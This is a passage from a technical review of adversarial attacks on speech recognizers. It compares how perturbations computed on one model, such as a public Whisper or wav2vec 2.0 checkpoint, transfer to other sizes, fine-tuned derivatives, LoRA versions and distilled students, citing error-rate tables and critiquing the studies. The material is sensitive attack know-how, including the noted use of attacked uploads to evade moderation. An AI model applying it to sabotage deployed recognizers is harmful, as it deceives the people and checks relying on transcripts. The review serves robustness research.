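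Deng and colleagues computed perturbations on wav2vec for 300 LibriSpeech recordings and tested them on two other recognizers, a Conformer (a Transformer with added convolutions) and a CRDNN (a network with convolutional and recurrent layers).

| Attack | wav2vec (source) | Conformer | CRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Plain iterative attack | 143.8% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| Translation-invariant gradients | 136.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
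| Rescaled inputs | 55.2% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| Added noise | 35.7% | 16.9% | 19.3% |
| Random masking | 44.1% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| Conjugate gradients | 92.7% | 16.7% | 30.2% |
| Altered spectrum | 84.2% | 22.4% | 21.4% |
| Shuffling within phonemes | 169.7% | 24.5% | 26.3% |

Rescaling the input reduced the damage to the source by more than half but still nearly doubled the WER on the Conformer, as would be expected if much of the plain attack's perturbation is fitted to peculiarities of wav2vec. Shuffling avoids this reduction in damage to the source and has the highest average on the two targets, 25.4%, slightly above the 23.5% for conjugate gradients, the best earlier method.

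The choice of models seems to matter more than the choice of attack. Deng and colleagues allowed each audio sample to change by up to 0.03, almost nine times Gao and colleagues' higher limit, and their best method raised the Conformer's error by about 23 points. Plain projected gradient descent raised error by 39 points when transferred from Whisper tiny to base. The 23-point figure may also overstate the newer method's effect, because there was no control with ordinary noise, which could cause some of the errors at that amplitude. These figures don't show how much shuffling would add between Whisper sizes, where the plain attack already transfers well.

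### Adding a term for the sound itself

Jin and colleagues change what the attacker optimizes instead of how the gradient is averaged. Their targeted attack already has a loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ that pushes the source model towards a chosen sentence. They take a recording $x_t$ of someone speaking that sentence and a speech model $E$, such as WavLM, and minimize

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \beta\,\bigl(1-\cos(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t))\bigr).$$

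The added term is zero when the representations of the attacked audio and the spoken sentence point in the same direction, and it rises to 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker takes $E$'s output from a lower layer, which mainly describes acoustic properties such as the spectrum. Later layers depend more on what each model learned to do with the sound. A perturbation that must also change the lower layers is less able to succeed just by exploiting a quirk in the source model's final output.

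The researchers added this term to three existing attacks on DeepSpeech 2, using 200 LibriSpeech recordings, and tested the results on Whisper large-v3. The attacks were targeted on DeepSpeech 2 but untargeted on Whisper, where an attack succeeded if more than half of the characters in the transcript were wrong.

| Original attack | Success without the term | Success with it | WER without | WER with | SNR without | SNR with |
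|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 29.5% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 77.1% | 8.8 dB | 8.8 dB |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 38.5% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 78.0% | 7.6 dB | 8.1 dB |
| FAAG | 10.5% | 42.0% | 31.4% | 63.6% | 15.0 dB | 13.1 dB |

Yakura and Sakuma's attack is designed to survive playback through a loudspeaker, and FAAG is designed for speed. FAAG gained the most, but the added term also made its perturbation about 25% stronger, so part of that gain may come from loudness. In the other two rows, the perturbation stayed as loud or became slightly quieter. On a commercial recognizer from Alibaba, the term raised the WER under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 29% to 58%, so the improvement isn't specific to Whisper.

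Neither model in this test is another Whisper size, and the perturbations have between 18% and 42% of the speech's amplitude. The results therefore show only that the extra term can help a loud perturbation transfer between unrelated recognizers. A perturbation at 30 or 35 dB has much less room for an audible trace of the spoken sentence, and it is an open question whether the term would still help.

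### Altering speech features instead of adding noise

Liao and colleagues drop the added noise altogether. Their feature-vocoder attack passes a recording through WavLM, which turns it into a series of feature vectors $E(x)$. The attacker changes these vectors slightly, and a vocoder $V$, a network that generates speech from features, produces a new recording:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_F \le 0.1\,\lVert E(x)\rVert_F.$$

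Here $\delta$ is a change to the features, and its overall size is at most 10% of theirs. WavLM and the vocoder stay fixed. The attacker adjusts $\delta$ over 50 steps to lower the probability Whisper small gives the correct words. The loss excludes special tokens, so the attack doesn't target the end token. One penalty discourages abrupt changes in the features between frames, and another discourages excess energy above 6,000 hertz.

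Changing the features fed to a vocoder, rather than the audio itself, is meant to rule out most of the perturbations that an ordinary attack could find. An attacker who can change every audio sample independently may find a pattern that only one model reacts to. A vocoder has learned to generate speech, so its output stays close to speech however the attacker changes the features. Other recognizers have also learned to respond to this kind of variation.

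On 999 LibriSpeech recordings, the attack raised the WER of Whisper small from 4.8% to 75.4%. Undefended Whisper large had a WER of 53.0% on the same audio. If large's clean WER is between 1% and 5%, the transfer ratio is about 0.7. The attack also transferred to Whisper tiny better than the other attacks Liao and colleagues tried, and it kept much of its effect on models trained with a defence.

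The attack also considerably degraded recognition outside the Whisper family, with WERs of 39.8% on a HuBERT recognizer and 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer. Sharing a model family therefore helped transfer less than in Gao and colleagues' tests. However, the attack directly changes the features of WavLM, which has nearly the same pretraining as HuBERT. Some of the transfer to HuBERT may come from this similarity, and Whisper small may contribute less than its usual description as the source model implies.

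Speech from a vocoder might be harder to transcribe even without an attack. When Liao and colleagues removed the attack loss, the WER was only 6.6%, so resynthesis alone does little harm. But they report only this one WER, apparently for Whisper small, and the other recognizers might transcribe vocoder speech less accurately. Removing the attack loss also leaves only the two penalties to minimize, so nothing pushes the optimization toward large changes. Random changes to the features, as large as the attack's, would better show how much of the damage depends on the direction the attacker chose.

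Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings to be indistinguishable. Their transcripts of the attacked speech had a WER of 5.5%, so people could still hear most of the original words.

### Why the distortion levels don't compare

The feature-vocoder attack's 53.0% on large, compared with Gao and colleagues' 31.8% on base at 35 dB, is not evidence that it is the stronger attack, because resynthesis changes the waveform much more, even when the recording sounds the same. At 35 dB, the attacked recording differs from the original waveform by only about 1.8% of its level.

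A single tone shows why. If the vocoder reproduces the tone at the right loudness but shifts its phase by an angle $\varphi$, the difference between the two waveforms has $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ times the amplitude of the tone, so

$$\mathrm{SNR} = -20\,\log_{10}\bigl(2\sin(\varphi/2)\bigr).$$

A phase shift of one degree lowers the SNR to 35 dB, and a shift of 90 degrees lowers it to −3 dB, which formally makes the "perturbation" stronger than the speech. Delaying a whole recording by one sample, or a sixteenth of a millisecond, gives an SNR of about 8 dB for a 1,000 Hz tone, although no listener would notice the delay. Vocoders aim for natural sound and don't usually preserve phase this exactly.

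The SNR of a resynthesized recording would therefore make the attack look far louder than it sounds. Still, the attacker has more freedom than one who must keep the SNR at 35 dB, and the WERs don't show how much of the success comes from this freedom.

Liao and colleagues recognize that they can't match the size of the changes across such different attacks. Instead, they discarded settings for which any of three automatic quality scores fell below 2.5, then chose the remaining setting that was most damaging on Whisper small. For projected gradient descent, this gave an amplitude limit of 0.02, which is 5.7 times Gao and colleagues' limit for 30 dB and would correspond to roughly 15 dB on equally loud recordings. So even the ordinary attacks in the two studies differ greatly in strength.

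When aimed directly at Whisper small, this louder projected gradient descent attack reached only 61%, less than Gao and colleagues reached on tiny or base. Small may be harder to attack, which would fit its resistance to noise, but different step sizes could also explain the gap. Liao and colleagues describe ordinary attacks as moderately effective when transferred to undefended Whisper models of other sizes. This description fits the tiny and base results better than their general remark that waveform attacks often transfer poorly.

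### From small to large or from large to small

Between Whisper tiny and base, the direction in which perturbations transfer better depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues' results allow eight comparisons (four attacks at two levels). In seven of them, perturbations from base did more damage to tiny, in points of WER, than perturbations from tiny did to base. But when the damage is measured as a share of what a direct attack does to the same target, transfer from tiny to base was stronger, also in seven of the eight. Most of the margins were small on both measures.

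These two findings are consistent if tiny is easier to break than base. The first-order account leads to the same expectation, because whether the signs of the two models' gradients match doesn't depend on which model is the source. As long as both gradients spread their magnitude over the recording in a similar way, a transferred perturbation should achieve about the same share of the gain from a direct attack in either direction, and the more fragile target will have the higher WER.

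With Speech2Text, by contrast, perturbations from a larger size to a smaller one did more damage than the reverse in all 24 comparisons (three pairs, four attacks, two levels), even when the damage is divided by that of a direct attack. This division is imprecise because the direct results for Speech2Text often reach the 100% at which Gao and colleagues capped the WER, but that can hardly reverse a gap as wide as 46 points against 14. The fragility of small targets explains only part of the difference, because larger sources also did more damage to the same target. Whisper tiny's error rose by 6.6 points with perturbations from Speech2Text small and by 12.2 with those from Speech2Text large. Perhaps a larger model relies on more of the features that other recognizers use, so its gradient is a better guide to theirs.

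Tiny and base may be too close in size to show such an effect, since base has only about twice as many parameters as tiny, while large has about 20 times as many as base. The feature-vocoder result shows that an attack can transfer from small to large, but Liao and colleagues used only small as the source in these English tests, so there is no result for the opposite direction to compare it with. Muting segments failed in both directions, so they don't help with the comparison either.

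Transfer between two models can be clearly stronger in one direction for reasons other than size. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 gave HuBERT an average WER of 11.3%, while those made on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 only 8.4%, although the two networks are about equally large. Xie and colleagues suspect that the pretraining objectives are responsible, but they did not test this. A more ordinary explanation is that their attack was also weaker on HuBERT itself, where WER ranged from 12.7% to 27.2%, than on wav2vec 2.0, where it reached 35.6% at best. Whisper sizes share the same objective, but the same kind of asymmetry could arise between them if the attack works badly on the source model.

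## From a public checkpoint to its fine-tuned derivatives

A fine-tuned derivative starts from its public parent's weights, whereas Whisper models of different sizes don't share starting weights. Abdullah and colleagues found that adversarial audio doesn't transfer, but named fine-tuned models as a possible exception. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues reported that perturbations computed only on the public parents raised the average WER of 12 fine-tuned derivatives from 16.4% to 92.6%.

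### Four public models in three languages

Nafez and colleagues assume an attacker who has the parent's weights and the correct transcript of each recording but never queries the private model. The parent models, which they call base models, are Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo and two recognizers with CTC decoding. The first of these two, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 53 languages. The second, MMS-1B, has about a billion parameters and comes from a project that covers more than 1,000 languages. Both CTC recognizers could already transcribe the test languages before the researchers fine-tuned them.

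The speech came from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. For Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, the researchers fine-tuned each parent on about 30 hours of speech and tested it on about four. They used the parent to compute an untargeted perturbation for every test recording, at an SNR of 27 dB, and gave the same perturbed file to the derivative. The table lists the WERs in percent. The last two columns give the transfer ratio, first for words and then for characters.

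| Language | Model | Parent, clean | Parent, attacked | Derivative, clean | Derivative, attacked | Ratio (words) | Ratio (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Whisper medium | 15.3 | 118.1 | 9.6 | 86.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Polish | Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13.4 | 128.0 | 9.6 | 68.4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Polish | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 18.8 | 102.0 | 12.2 | 86.2 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Polish | MMS-1B | 12.9 | 104.7 | 8.9 | 84.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
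| Portuguese | Whisper medium | 22.2 | 147.9 | 12.5 | 83.6 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Portuguese | Whisper large-v3-turbo | 16.9 | 158.6 | 12.6 | 75.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 30.0 | 117.2 | 19.8 | 109.9 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Portuguese | MMS-1B | 19.8 | 171.0 | 14.2 | 97.9 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Arabic | Whisper medium | 38.4 | 164.2 | 24.7 | 110.0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | Whisper large-v3-turbo | 37.2 | 158.4 | 24.9 | 106.1 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
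| Arabic | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 35.0 | 124.9 | 22.9 | 105.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | MMS-1B | 34.1 | 136.4 | 24.7 | 97.3 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

For Whisper medium in Polish, the derivative's WER rose from 9.6% to 86.7%, or 77.1 points. This was 0.75 times the parent's increase of 102.8 points, from 15.3% to 118.1%. Across all 12 pairs, the derivative's WER rose by 59 to 90 points. In Portuguese, the wav2vec 2.0 derivative's WER rose slightly more than its parent's, because fine-tuning had improved its clean transcripts and the attack eliminated that improvement.

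Ordinary damage to the sound has a much smaller effect than the attack, which raised the error rates of the Polish wav2vec 2.0 derivative and the MMS-1B derivative to about 85%. Babble with four times the amplitude of the attack raised them from 12.2% to 22.6% and from 8.9% to 15.6%, respectively. Compression of the kind used in mobile phone calls, at 6.7 kilobits per second, raised them to 29.1% and 20.1%.

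The contribution of the shared weights to the transfer is harder to determine. For wav2vec 2.0, the ratios range from 0.89 to 1.03, about twice what Xie and colleagues mostly found between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which share no weights. For the two Whisper models, they range from 0.45 to 0.75, which overlaps with the range of 0.31 to 0.61 calculated from Gao and colleagues' figures for Whisper tiny and base.

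The overlap makes the derivatives look safer than they are. Gao and colleagues capped WER at 100%, which keeps the denominator small. Tiny and base lost 39 to 52 points at 30 dB, while the Whisper derivatives lost 59 to 85 points at 27 dB. But the two sets of results also differ in language and in how loud the perturbations were. A cleaner test would attack the same fine-tuned Whisper medium separately with a perturbation made on its parent and an equally loud one made on Whisper small. Nafez and colleagues do not report that comparison, so their results show how large the danger is but not how much of it comes from the inherited weights.

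### Word errors and character errors

The attacked parents' error rates exceed 100% because the models invented words. If $C$ is the number of words the model gets right, the reference has $N = S + D + C$ words, so

$$\frac{I}{N} = \mathrm{WER} - 1 + \frac{C}{N}.$$

At a WER of 118.1%, Whisper medium must have inserted at least 18 words for every 100 that the speaker said. These insertions lower the transfer ratio. Counting the parent's WER as 100% would raise the Polish ratio from 0.75 to 0.91 for Whisper medium and from 0.51 to 0.68 for turbo. This correction is rough because a proper cap would apply to each recording, not to the average.

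Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words. Nafez and colleagues report it for every model, and the average for the derivatives rose from 4.3% to 48.3%. For Whisper medium in Polish, the parent's CER rose from 5.9% to 83.2% and the derivative's from 2.7% to 46.0%, so the ratio of the increases falls to 43.3/77.3, or 0.56. The CER ratio is lower than the WER ratio in eight of the 12 pairs, and in the other four it is higher by at most 0.06.

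This is because a single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. Under attack, the derivative gets most words wrong but keeps about half of the letters, so its transcript still partly follows the sound of the speech. The parent's CER is one that unrelated Polish text might get, since any two Polish sentences share some letters by chance.

Character error rate (CER) is a better measure than WER of how much of a weakness survives fine-tuning, because WER barely differs between a damaged transcript and an unrelated one, even though both are useless to a reader. Measured by CER, the Whisper derivatives suffered 41% to 68% of their parents' damage and the wav2vec 2.0 derivatives 81% to 99%. Turbo has the lowest ratios in Polish and Portuguese on both measures, so invented text cannot be the whole explanation. In Arabic, turbo does no better than medium.

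### Loops, unrelated sentences and broken words

Attacks on Whisper can make it output repeating loops or fluent text unrelated to the recording. Nafez and colleagues consider the fluent text especially dangerous because readers can't tell from the transcript that it is wrong.

In the CTC models, by contrast, an error stays near the damaged sound because the models do not feed their output back in and the number of frames limits the length of the text. In one example, the Polish words "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte", which a reader would immediately recognize as an error.

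This example also shows how a CTC model can have a very high WER. The three spoken words became five fragments, which count as three substitutions and two insertions, for a WER of 167%. Yet only six of the 18 characters, counting spaces, are wrong (33%). Such broken words presumably explain how MMS-1B reached 171% in Portuguese, the highest figure in the table, even though it has no decoder that could get stuck in a loop.

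Nafez and colleagues describe Whisper's errors as mostly insertions, but the averages make that doubtful. By the formula above, insertions outnumber the other errors only if

$$\frac{C}{N} > 1 - \frac{\mathrm{WER}}{2}.$$

This would require the Polish parent to get 41% of the words right despite the attack, and the derivative 57%. That could happen if the transcripts of a few recordings ended in very long loops while many other recordings were transcribed almost correctly. It seems more likely that Whisper usually replaces the speaker's words and less often adds extra ones. The researchers give examples of the types of error but do not count them.

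All four Whisper derivatives in Polish and Portuguese stayed below 100% WER, although every parent was above it. Fine-tuning on short sentences read from a prompt may have made the models less likely to produce endless loops and subtitle credits. If so, part of the gap between parent and derivative would come from a change in how the model fails, and fine-tuning might have changed the underlying weakness less than the WERs suggest.

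### From two hours of fine-tuning data to a thousand

Nafez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on far more than thirty hours of speech gave little extra protection against the attack. They used about 1,010 hours of speech from the Polish parliament, held back 10 hours for testing, and trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 XLSR on the rest in a single pass. They tested the models after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. The clean WER fell steadily, but the WER under attack fell by only four to five points over the whole run and was still about 82% at the end.

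Whisper medium was also fine-tuned on only about 2.5 hours of Finnish and 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, expanded fourfold by altering the recordings. The attack raised the error rate of the Finnish derivative from 15.8% to 96.3% and that of the Vietnamese one from 20.7% to 94.3%. The transfer ratios are 0.71 and 0.56 for words and 0.61 and 0.57 for characters, similar to those for Whisper medium fine-tuned on 30 hours. Any protection from fine-tuning seems to come from the first few hours of data and hardly grows with more, though the comparison mixes different languages.

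An older result from another group is consistent with this. Olivier and Raj attacked the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base network, and the attack degraded the recognizer fine-tuned from it on 960 hours more than the one fine-tuned on 100 hours.

Nafez and colleagues conclude that the weakness is fundamental and doesn't come from a shortage of suitable data. The experiment supports the conclusion about data, but it doesn't establish that the weakness is fundamental, because the amount of audio doesn't alone determine how far fine-tuning moves the weights. A higher learning rate or many more passes over the recordings could change the model more than one pass over 1,000 hours at a low learning rate, but the researchers varied neither in this test.

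### Why fine-tuning leaves the weak directions in place

The first-order account given earlier offers a reason why more data helps so little. Let $g_b$ be the parent's gradient for a recording and $g_t = g_b + r$ the derivative's, so that $r$ is the change due to fine-tuning. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ along the signs of $g_b$ then raises the derivative's loss by about

$$g_t \cdot \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_b) = \epsilon\,\lVert g_b\rVert_1 + \epsilon\, r\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_b).$$

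The term $\epsilon\lVert g_b\rVert_1$ is the rise in the parent's loss. Fine-tuning weakens the attack only if $r$ tends to point against the signs of $g_b$. If $r$ is unrelated to those signs, its contributions roughly cancel over many thousands of samples, and the attack raises the derivative's loss about as much as the parent's, even if $r$ is large.

In the earlier toy example, the gradient was $(3, -2, 1)$ and the best perturbation, $(e, -e, e)$, raised the loss by $6e$. If fine-tuning adds $(-1, 3, 4)$ to this gradient, the derivative's gradient is $(2, 1, 5)$. The second and third entries have changed a great deal, and the second has switched sign, but the old perturbation still raises the loss by $2e - e + 5e = 6e$. An attacker with the derivative's weights could raise it by $8e$, so fine-tuning has created new weaknesses without removing the old one.

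Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on clean recordings but doesn't reward a smaller response to the parent model's perturbations. A thousand hours of clean speech can therefore improve the clean WER and leave that response nearly unchanged. The training method that Nafez and colleagues propose as a defence also rewards a smaller response.

The calculation explains the flat curve better than it explains the initial drop from parent to derivative. Part of that drop may occur because the derivative is more certain of the right words in its own domain, so the same rise in loss changes fewer of them. Another part may come from the length of the attack. Over 50 steps, the perturbation adapts to details of the parent's loss that the first-order formula leaves out and that fine-tuning could easily disturb.

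Nafez and colleagues call the perturbations that survive fine-tuning "fundamental". Since they define these perturbations by their survival, the term describes the result without explaining it. A direct test would be to measure how often the signs of the two models' gradients agree at each stage of the parliamentary run.

### Transferred and direct attacks on the same derivative

Nafez and colleagues claim that transferred attacks are nearly as strong as white-box attacks, but all the derivatives they attacked directly, in Polish and Portuguese, had a defence. Standard adversarial fine-tuning is the most useful of these defences here because it trains the model on perturbations computed against that model and doesn't specifically target the parent's. The last column of the table gives the rise in WER under the parent's perturbations divided by the rise under a direct attack.

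| Language | Defended model | Clean | Attack from parent | Direct attack | Share of direct damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Whisper medium | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% | 0.71 |
| Polish | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 17.3% | 33.7% | 54.1% | 0.45 |
| Portuguese | Whisper medium | 16.1% | 42.9% | 57.8% | 0.64 |
| Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 26.4% | 41.9% | 61.6% | 0.44 |

The transferred attack is clearly weaker than the direct one on these models. However, adversarial fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's gradients, so the gap may be smaller on an ordinary fine-tuned model.

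For ordinary derivatives, the best available stand-in for a direct attack on the derivative is the direct attack on its parent. If a direct attack could harm the derivative as much as it harmed the parent, the last two columns of the first table would give the share of that harm achieved by the transferred attack. On the two measures, these shares are at least 0.81 for wav2vec 2.0, 0.51 to 0.75 for Whisper medium, and 0.41 to 0.68 for turbo. The claim that transferred attacks are nearly as strong as white-box attacks is therefore plausible for wav2vec 2.0, but it goes beyond the evidence for Whisper.

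Another of their experiments suggests that matching a direct attack is difficult even with a nearly identical source model. They fine-tuned two models from the same parent with the same data, defence and settings, changing only the random seed. Perturbations computed on one raised the other's WER by 75% to 80% as much as a direct attack did. A private derivative seems to have some weaknesses of its own that only an attacker with its weights can find.

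### Frozen encoders and low-rank adapters

Developers often leave most of a public model unchanged, which should make its weaknesses even more likely to carry over. In the simplest case, they freeze the encoder and train a new recognizer on its output. Wu, Zheng and colleagues built such systems on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021). Their attacker knows only the encoder and looks for the perturbation that changes the encoder's internal vectors the most. The table gives the WER on recordings that both systems transcribed perfectly without an attack.

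| Perturbation | wav2vec 2.0 system | HuBERT system |
|---|---|---|
| Computed on the system's own encoder | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| Computed on the other encoder | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Random noise at the same level | 0.5% | 0.05% |

This experiment includes the control missing for the Whisper derivatives, a perturbation from a similar model with different weights. Sharing the encoder made the attack about 3.5 times as damaging to the wav2vec 2.0 system and 14 times as damaging to the HuBERT system. The same perturbations also disrupted eight other tasks. On wav2vec 2.0, for example, accuracy at recognizing a speaker's intent fell from 100% to 56% with a perturbation from its own encoder and to 88% with one from HuBERT. Wu and colleagues used only 100 recordings at a time, but they repeated each test three times, and the differences are far larger than the variation between repeats.

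Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common compromise between a frozen model and full fine-tuning. It keeps each chosen weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Whisper medium has square weight matrices of width 1,024. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 16,384 entries, compared with about a million in $W$. The correction can act in only eight directions per matrix, though it can be large in those directions.

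The available measurements of transfer to LoRA derivatives come from image models. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) computed perturbations on three public image encoders and tested them on versions adapted to classify photographs. The versions with rank-8 LoRA adapters classified only 5% to 16% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% to 92% for the fully fine-tuned versions.

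The attack's failure after full fine-tuning contrasts sharply with the speech results. This may be because the image encoders had to learn a new task, while a fine-tuned Whisper still transcribes speech. Olivier and Raj's result counts against this explanation, because their wav2vec 2.0 network also learned a new task after pretraining, and perturbations from the original network still worked. The type of output may matter more, since a classifier's single label can stay correct when the loss rises moderately, while a transcript has many words that can go wrong.

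Full fine-tuning doesn't always protect image models well. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) reports a success rate just under 10% higher on LoRA derivatives than on fully fine-tuned ones with similar clean accuracy. Perturbations made with a public encoder also cut the score of an object detector fine-tuned from that encoder, from 51.5 to 35.6. Both groups still found LoRA derivatives easier to attack from the public model.

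LoRA appears more resistant when the perturbation comes from another derivative instead of the parent. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) compares several ways of adapting one image model by training few parameters. Perturbations made using a model with one kind of inserted adapter left a model with a similar adapter at 40.7% accuracy and a LoRA model at 49.1%. LoRA was the most resistant method overall, with an average accuracy of about 51%. These findings are compatible if a LoRA model stays close to the parent while other adapters add weaknesses that a LoRA model doesn't share.

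If these patterns hold for speech, a Whisper derivative made with LoRA should be at least as vulnerable as a fully fine-tuned one, though this is an untested guess. The difference could be small, because full fine-tuning already leaves so much of the weakness in place.

### Attacks and conditions outside the tests

All 12 parent-derivative pairs come from one research group, which says earlier work had not studied this kind of transfer systematically. The group fine-tuned each model once and gives no error bars, citing the cost of repeated training. Each language has four hours of test speech, so chance in the selection of recordings is unlikely to explain a rise of 59 points or more. A second training run could still change the transfer ratios, so small differences between models or languages mean little.

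All the attacked recordings were digital files. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone would alter the perturbation before it reached the recognizer. The attacker also needs the complete recording in advance, which rules out live speech. Neither obstacle affects someone who uploads a file to evade automatic moderation, keyword search or compliance checks. Nafez and colleagues give these uses as their reason for studying untargeted attacks.

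They tested no targeted attacks, and success with untargeted attacks is little evidence that targeted ones would work. *Watch What You Pretrain For* shows that attacks designed to produce a chosen sentence can transfer between self-supervised recognizers, and Olivier and Raj had partial success transferring them between two recognizers fine-tuned from the same wav2vec 2.0 network. There is no comparable result for a Whisper model and its fine-tuned derivative.

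Nafez and colleagues also did not test universal perturbations such as muting segments. A derivative inherits its parent's end token along with the rest of the network, so these segments should transfer to it far better than to a model of a different size. But Raina and colleagues' segment for Whisper medium lost most of its effect when only the spoken language and the task changed. A segment that depends so heavily on the decoder's state might not work after the model is fine-tuned in a new language, even if untargeted perturbations do.

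## Later versions, distilled models and models that reuse Whisper's encoder

Fine-tuned models keep every layer of their parent, but other models descended from Whisper keep only some of its parts. These include OpenAI's later versions, distilled models with a shorter decoder, and language models that receive speech through a Whisper encoder. Searches found no published measurements of transfer from large-v2 to large-v3, from large-v3 to turbo, from a teacher to its distilled model, or from a released Whisper model to a speech language model. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the parts each model inherits, supported where possible by experiments on other recognizers.

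### The inherited parts

Large-v2 was trained for longer than large and, according to Hugging Face, which hosts public copies of the models, has the same architecture. *Distil-Whisper* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2023) calls it a retrained version of large, which suggests new weights but doesn't settle whether OpenAI started again from random weights.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI started training large-v3 from large-v2's weights, as the model card, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, doesn't specify this. The card lists two design changes: the spectrogram has 128 frequency bands instead of 80, and the vocabulary has a new token for Cantonese. OpenAI trained the model for two passes over 5 million hours of audio, 4 million of which were transcribed using large-v2. At least the first layer can't have been copied unchanged from large-v2. In *Does not work with new large-v3 model?*, OdinIversen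 posted an error message showing that this layer requires 128 bands and fails on a spectrogram with 80.

After shortening large-v3's decoder to make turbo, OpenAI trained the model for two more passes over the multilingual transcription data, leaving out the translation data. This extra training may therefore have been nearly as long as the whole training of large-v3. OpenAI doesn't say in the model card whether it changed the encoder, and has not disclosed its training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Comparing the weights of the two released encoders would show whether the encoder changed.

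The inheritance is clearest for Distil-Whisper. Gandhi and colleagues copied the teacher's whole encoder and froze it. They built a two-layer decoder from the teacher's first and last decoder layers, then trained it to minimize

$$L = 0.8\,L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{PL}}.$$

The first term of the training loss falls as the student's probabilities for all candidate tokens approach the teacher's, which requires a common vocabulary. The second falls as the student gives more probability to a transcript that large-v2 wrote. Distil-large-v2 has the same encoder as large-v2, which accounts for 637 million of the student's 756 million parameters, or 84%. A system that already runs large-v2 can therefore run the student too by adding only 119 million parameters. Hugging Face's *Distil-Large-v3.5* describes a newer student of large-v3 with the same design.

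| Model | Encoder weights | Decoder layers | Frequency bands | Vocabulary | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | retrained | 32 | 80 | as large | as large, 2.5 times as many passes |
| large-v3 | retrained, starting point not stated | 32 | 128 | one token added | 1 million hours with weak labels, 4 million labelled by large-v2 |
| large-v3-turbo | from large-v3, possibly trained further | 4 | 128 | as large-v3 | large-v3's transcription data |
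| distil-medium.en | copied from medium.en | 2 | 80 | as medium.en | 21,170 hours labelled by large-v2 |
| distil-large-v2 | copied from large-v2 | 2 | 80 | as large-v2 | 21,170 hours labelled by large-v2 |
| distil-large-v3.5 | copied from large-v3 | 2 | 128 | as large-v3 | 98,000 hours of public data |

One published attack was tested on the later versions, but the tests don't measure any of these links. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports perturbations that made large-v3 accept all 10 chosen commands. Their average SNR was 23.5 dB, which puts the perturbation at 6.7% of the original amplitude. The researchers also tested the attack on large-v2 through OpenAI's paid service. Large-v2 was a target there, so the results don't show how a perturbation computed on large-v2 would affect large-v3.

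### A copied encoder with a new decoder

An untargeted perturbation computed on large-v2 should badly damage distil-large-v2's transcription too, because both encoders produce the same corrupted vectors and only the decoders can respond differently.

The shared encoder also brings the two models' gradients closer together. Write $h$ for the encoder's output and $J_E$ for the matrix that describes how $h$ changes with each audio sample. The gradients of the teacher's loss $L_T$ and the student's loss $L_S$ are

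$$\nabla_x L_T = J_E^{\top}\,\nabla_h L_T, \qquad \nabla_x L_S = J_E^{\top}\,\nabla_h L_S.$$

Suppose a recording has two samples and the encoder's output $h$ has two entries. The encoder amplifies the first sample tenfold and passes the second on unchanged. Suppose also that the decoders' responses are unrelated, with a gradient at the encoder's output of $(1, 1)$ for the teacher and $(1, -1)$ for the student. The gradients at the waveform are then $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The best perturbation against the teacher, $(e, e)$, raises the student's loss by $9e$ out of a possible $11e$. If the encoder amplified neither sample, the same perturbation would leave the student's loss unchanged. The effect depends on both decoders getting worse when the amplified entry rises, which is likely for a severe disturbance but not certain.

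Older experiments support the prediction. In tests by Olivier and Raj and by Wu and colleagues, untargeted perturbations did far more damage to a system that contained the attacked encoder than to one that didn't. Gandhi and colleagues also report that noise degrades the teacher and student models similarly, which they attribute to the shared encoder. This is weaker support, because resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to attack.

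The new decoder could weaken or strengthen the effect. If Whisper's decoder can override damaged sound, as Xie and colleagues suggest, two layers can probably do this less well than 32, and the attack would affect the student more than its teacher. On the other hand, distil-large-v2 is less prone to inventing text. On long recordings, its insertions came to 2.1% of the words, compared with 3.3% for large-v2, though its substitutions were higher, at 5.3% compared with 3.9%. A lower WER under attack might only mean that the student produces shorter nonsense, so a test should also report character errors.

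A simple test would compute perturbations on large-v2 for a few hundred LibriSpeech recordings at 35 dB, then run the perturbed recordings through distil-large-v2 and the original large. Large has the same architecture as large-v2 and was trained on the same data, but its encoder was not copied from large-v2 as distil-large-v2's was. If the copied encoder matters as much as expected, distil-large-v2 should make far more errors than large, even though its decoder differs in depth from large-v2's.

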